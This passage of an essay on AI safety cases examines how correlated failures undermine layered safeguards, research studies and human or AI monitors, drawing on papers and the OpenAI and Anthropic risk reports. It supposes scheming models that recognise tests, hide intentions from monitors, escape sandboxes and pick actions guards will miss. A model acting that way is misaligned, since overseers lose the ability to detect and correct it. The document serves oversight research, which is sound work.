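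Developers could try to confirm independence by testing the safeguards together. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independence implies that both fail in one case in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, developers would need about 30,000 trials with no joint failure to show that the rate is no higher than that. For three safeguards they would need 3 million, as many as they would need to test the complete system to the same standard, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

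### Ten correct studies and a wrong conclusion

The same problem affects research on whether a model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a company that uses AI agents to do much of this research. The agents' studies feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the company's next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents themselves are not scheming and don't try to sabotage the work.

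Some of the agents' studies may simply be wrong. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can be badly wrong even if each study is correct and honest about its own uncertainty, because the uncertainties are correlated. They name three sources of correlation:

- **The agents.** Copies of a model share weights and training data, and agents trained with the same reward system inherit its biases.
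- **The human reviewers.** People tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake.
- **The research process.** Studies share assumptions, methods and concepts.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the company runs ten studies on its new model. A safe model has a 0.9 chance of passing each one and a scheming model has a 0.3 chance. The new model passes all ten. If the studies are independent,

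P(passes all ten | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

P(passes all ten | scheming) = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, and it measures how strongly the results favour the view that the model is safe. Here it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well in every study and passes each with probability 0.9, just as a safe model does. Then

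P(passes all ten | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

and the likelihood ratio is about 10. If the company had thought there was a one in five chance that the model was scheming, the first calculation would reduce this to about one in 236,000. The second reduces it to one in 41. No study reported anything false, since the model really did pass them all.

More studies of the same kind barely help. If q is the chance that the shared assumption is false, the ratio after n studies is

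1 / [q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ]

With q at 10%, the ratio is 9 after four studies and can never exceed 10. The company would do better to examine the assumption than to add more studies that rely on it. If it reduced q to 1%, the limit would rise to 100. It could also divide the ten studies into two groups of five that rely on different assumptions. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the other, the ratio is about 93.

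Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as two studies' use of the same interpretability tool, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing studies in pairs can miss others. Suppose checks A and B each fail half the time, independently, and check C fails whenever A and B both fail or both succeed. Any two of the checks look independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent.

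Correlated failures can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would lose its value at the same time.

Human researchers also share assumptions. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not get the chance to correct themselves, because a company that wrongly concludes a very capable model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. They also expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, and expect far more of it to review. This argument about future systems is plausible, but they have not measured how correlated such research is. They accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy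 to catch.

### How often overseers make the same mistakes

Shi and colleagues measured how far people's errors overlap with those of Sonnet and Gemini, the two models in their study of subtasks. They used the correlation φ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if both sides make errors on exactly the same questions. φ was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models.

These values are high enough to remove most of the benefit of a second checker. If two checkers each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

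P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p)

Suppose each checker misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss one action in 10,000, so adding the second checker would cut misses by a factor of 100. If the correlation between their errors (φ) were 0.41, both would miss about one in 240, and the second checker would cut misses by a factor of only 2.4. With φ at 0.60, the factor would be 1.7.

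These illustrations are not predictions for real guards. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people and models often get wrong, and we may not be able to infer much about rare failures from error rates of more than a third. Some of the overlap probably arises because certain questions are hard for everyone, just as certain inputs were hard for the students who wrote the missile program.

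The results still show that using an AI guard from another developer is not enough to make its errors independent, since Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies. A guard built on the same model as the system it checks could share even more of its errors, though Shi and colleagues did not report testing this. A correlation measured on honest mistakes also doesn't account for a scheming model, which would miss detection more often because it would look for actions its guard was likely to miss.

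Pairing a model with people worked somewhat better than pairing it with another model. On the questions held back for testing, at least one of the pair was right 78.1% to 79.1% of the time when people were paired with a model, compared with 74.9% when two models were paired. People also corrected a relatively large share of the models' errors on questions about deception, where an independent check would be particularly valuable.

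A company can't easily use these corrections, because it doesn't know in advance who is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and the AI answer was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better source. A guard can more simply block an action if either the person or the model objects. This uses every correct objection, but it also includes the false alarms from both.

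People also made more of the same errors as a model after seeing its suggestions. With Sonnet's suggested answers, the share of questions that both the person and Sonnet got wrong rose from about 22% to 28%. People's accuracy on unsafe plans by AI agents fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. A company that wants a second opinion from a reviewer should probably get the reviewer's answer before showing them the model's.

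### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine their evidence

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

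OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system of measures that back each other up: training that aligns the model, sandboxes that isolate it, safeguards that block dangerous outputs, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI emphasizes sandboxes. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

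This mixture is more promising than several AI monitors would be, because a sandbox is conventional software and doesn't inherit flaws in the model's training data. But a more capable model could weaken all the safeguards at once, since it may be better at recognising alignment tests, hiding its intentions from a monitor and finding security holes in the sandbox. If OpenAI measured each safeguard's failure rate with a weaker model, all the measured rates could be too low for a more capable one.

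Anthropic's reports instead divide the risk by pathway. The general risk report of February 2026 considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions within major governments. The report also has a section on other pathways, which is important because adding up the risks gives a valid upper limit on the total only if the list is complete, though the pathways don't need to be independent.

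The evidence about the model is more closely connected. In another February report, on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". The company did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If the company was wrong about deception, it loses much of the support for its view of the model's goals, because a sufficiently deceptive model could pass an alignment audit and also behave well in everyday use. The audit and the everyday record are therefore not two independent reasons for confidence.

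Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, examines several problems that could make different lines of evidence fail together. It assesses whether the model can keep secrets and whether it can reason without revealing its reasoning. It also considers whether contamination of the training process might have taught the model to score well on a safety measure without making it safer. The report draws on experience with earlier models, patterns of use and monitoring during training. It also lists observations that could change its assessment.

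The company's risk report of August 2026 has the most explicit structure. It separates known from unknown kinds of misalignment, and misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Its central claim is that the company's models probably can't plan or act covertly without the company's oversight picking up evidence. Many other claims in the report depend on this one, because the absence of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. The central claim therefore has the same role as the shared assumption in the ten studies, and further clean records can't make up for doubt about it.

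The August report also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm, that many would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and that the company would detect at least one and respond. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts. But if there is a 5% chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of attempt at all, the chance of catching one can't exceed 95%, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

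In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, the company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because of uncertainty, which came partly from recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That seems a sensible response to doubts that may affect several arguments at once. But the size of the adjustment was a judgement, and another company could judge the same evidence differently.

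Outside reviewers have also questioned how Anthropic gets from its evidence to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more critical. It concluded that the general February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Some of METR's objections concerned the overall argument and the interpretation of results, so more accurate measurements alone would not have resolved them.

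OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement's conflict-of-interest rules can reduce the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, but they don't prevent the groups from relying on the same mistaken assumption about the model. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes. The assessments will provide more independent evidence if the groups use different methods, and Goodfire's work on the insides of networks at least starts from something other than tests of behaviour.

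### Searching for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter way to write safety cases, called Assurance 2.0, partly to counter confirmation bias. They want the subclaims at each step to logically guarantee the claim above them. Any condition this depends on, such as the subclaims covering every possibility, becomes a claim that needs its own support.

A safety case also has to justify the step from a measurement, such as "the model passed ten tests for scheming," to the conclusion people draw from it, such as "the model is not scheming." Reviewers ask how much the evidence raises their belief in the conclusion and whether it would support the opposite conclusion just as well. Passing the tests is not evidence against scheming if a scheming model would also have passed.

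Anyone reviewing the case can attach a defeater, a recorded doubt about any part of it. The developers must then refute the defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the example of the ten studies, a reviewer might write, "The model may know that it is being tested." If the developers attached this doubt to all ten studies, they could see that the studies did not provide ten independent reasons for confidence.

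Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on their imaginary robot company, starting from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own models. They raised doubts about the time between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the model's abilities while the case is in force, and dangerous code already in robots sold to customers, and some of these doubts remained unresolved. A doubt that would defeat an argument based only on the model's inability to scheme mattered less when the company had other safeguards. But those safeguards help only if the ability that defeats the first argument doesn't also let the model get past them.

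The main limit of this method is that somebody has to think of the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a conclusion only when they can't conceive of any new information that would change it. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the imagination of the reviewers, who may have the same blind spots as the developers. Using many copies of one AI model to search for defeaters would produce a longer list but might not remove those blind spots.

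### Calculating with dependence

Once developers have found a shared assumption, they can include it in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items with arrows pointing to it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using these networks to map correlations between pieces of evidence. For the ten studies, the network would have one item for whether the model is scheming and another for whether it can recognise tests, both with arrows to every study. Software would then calculate the likelihood ratio of 10 from the network.

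However, the network requires probabilities that often nobody has measured. The ten studies give a ratio of almost 100 if the shared assumption has a 1% chance of being false, but only 3.3 if the chance is 30%. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on one expert judgement of that chance. Larger networks require many such judgements, since an item that depends on ten yes-or-no items can require 1,024 separate probabilities. And if the designers don't know that two studies are connected, the network treats them as unrelated.

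A more cautious method, which Bloomfield and Rushby also mention, is to assume roughly the worst about how doubts combine. For claims that must all hold, this means adding up the doubts. But if a case has 20 such claims and developers are 95% sure of each, the 5% doubts add up to 100% and the method gives no assurance. For safeguards that back each other up, the worst case is that the others fail whenever the best one does, so the extra safeguards don't lower the estimated risk.

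### Relying on fewer studies

A safety case that combines less evidence has fewer correlations to get wrong. Ideally, one decisive study would settle whether a model is scheming. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a decisive argument from nuclear power. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core is designed not to contain enough of the necessary material. This argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent might be to keep it on a computer with no physical connection to any network. That could rule out a particular action, but it would not show that the model has no hidden objective, and many jobs require a connection.

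Developers could instead ask an AI agent to pick the most important studies from a large collection. Bowkis and colleagues object that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. They suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture the whole collection's findings. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the original conclusions, and the new studies score higher when its predictions are better. People could check such a small set more carefully, which would make errors shared by the original studies easier to look for. But the method wouldn't make those errors less likely, and if every original study relied on the same false assumption, the new ones could reproduce all their conclusions and earn a perfect score.

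Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing the whole process with planted errors. One team would use an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team would use other agents to try to find them. The researchers would record which mistakes survived each kind of review. If they ran several kinds of review on the same papers, they could count how often every review missed the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson counted joint failures. The count would cover only the kinds of mistake the first team thought to plant, but it would replace some guesses in a belief network with measurements.
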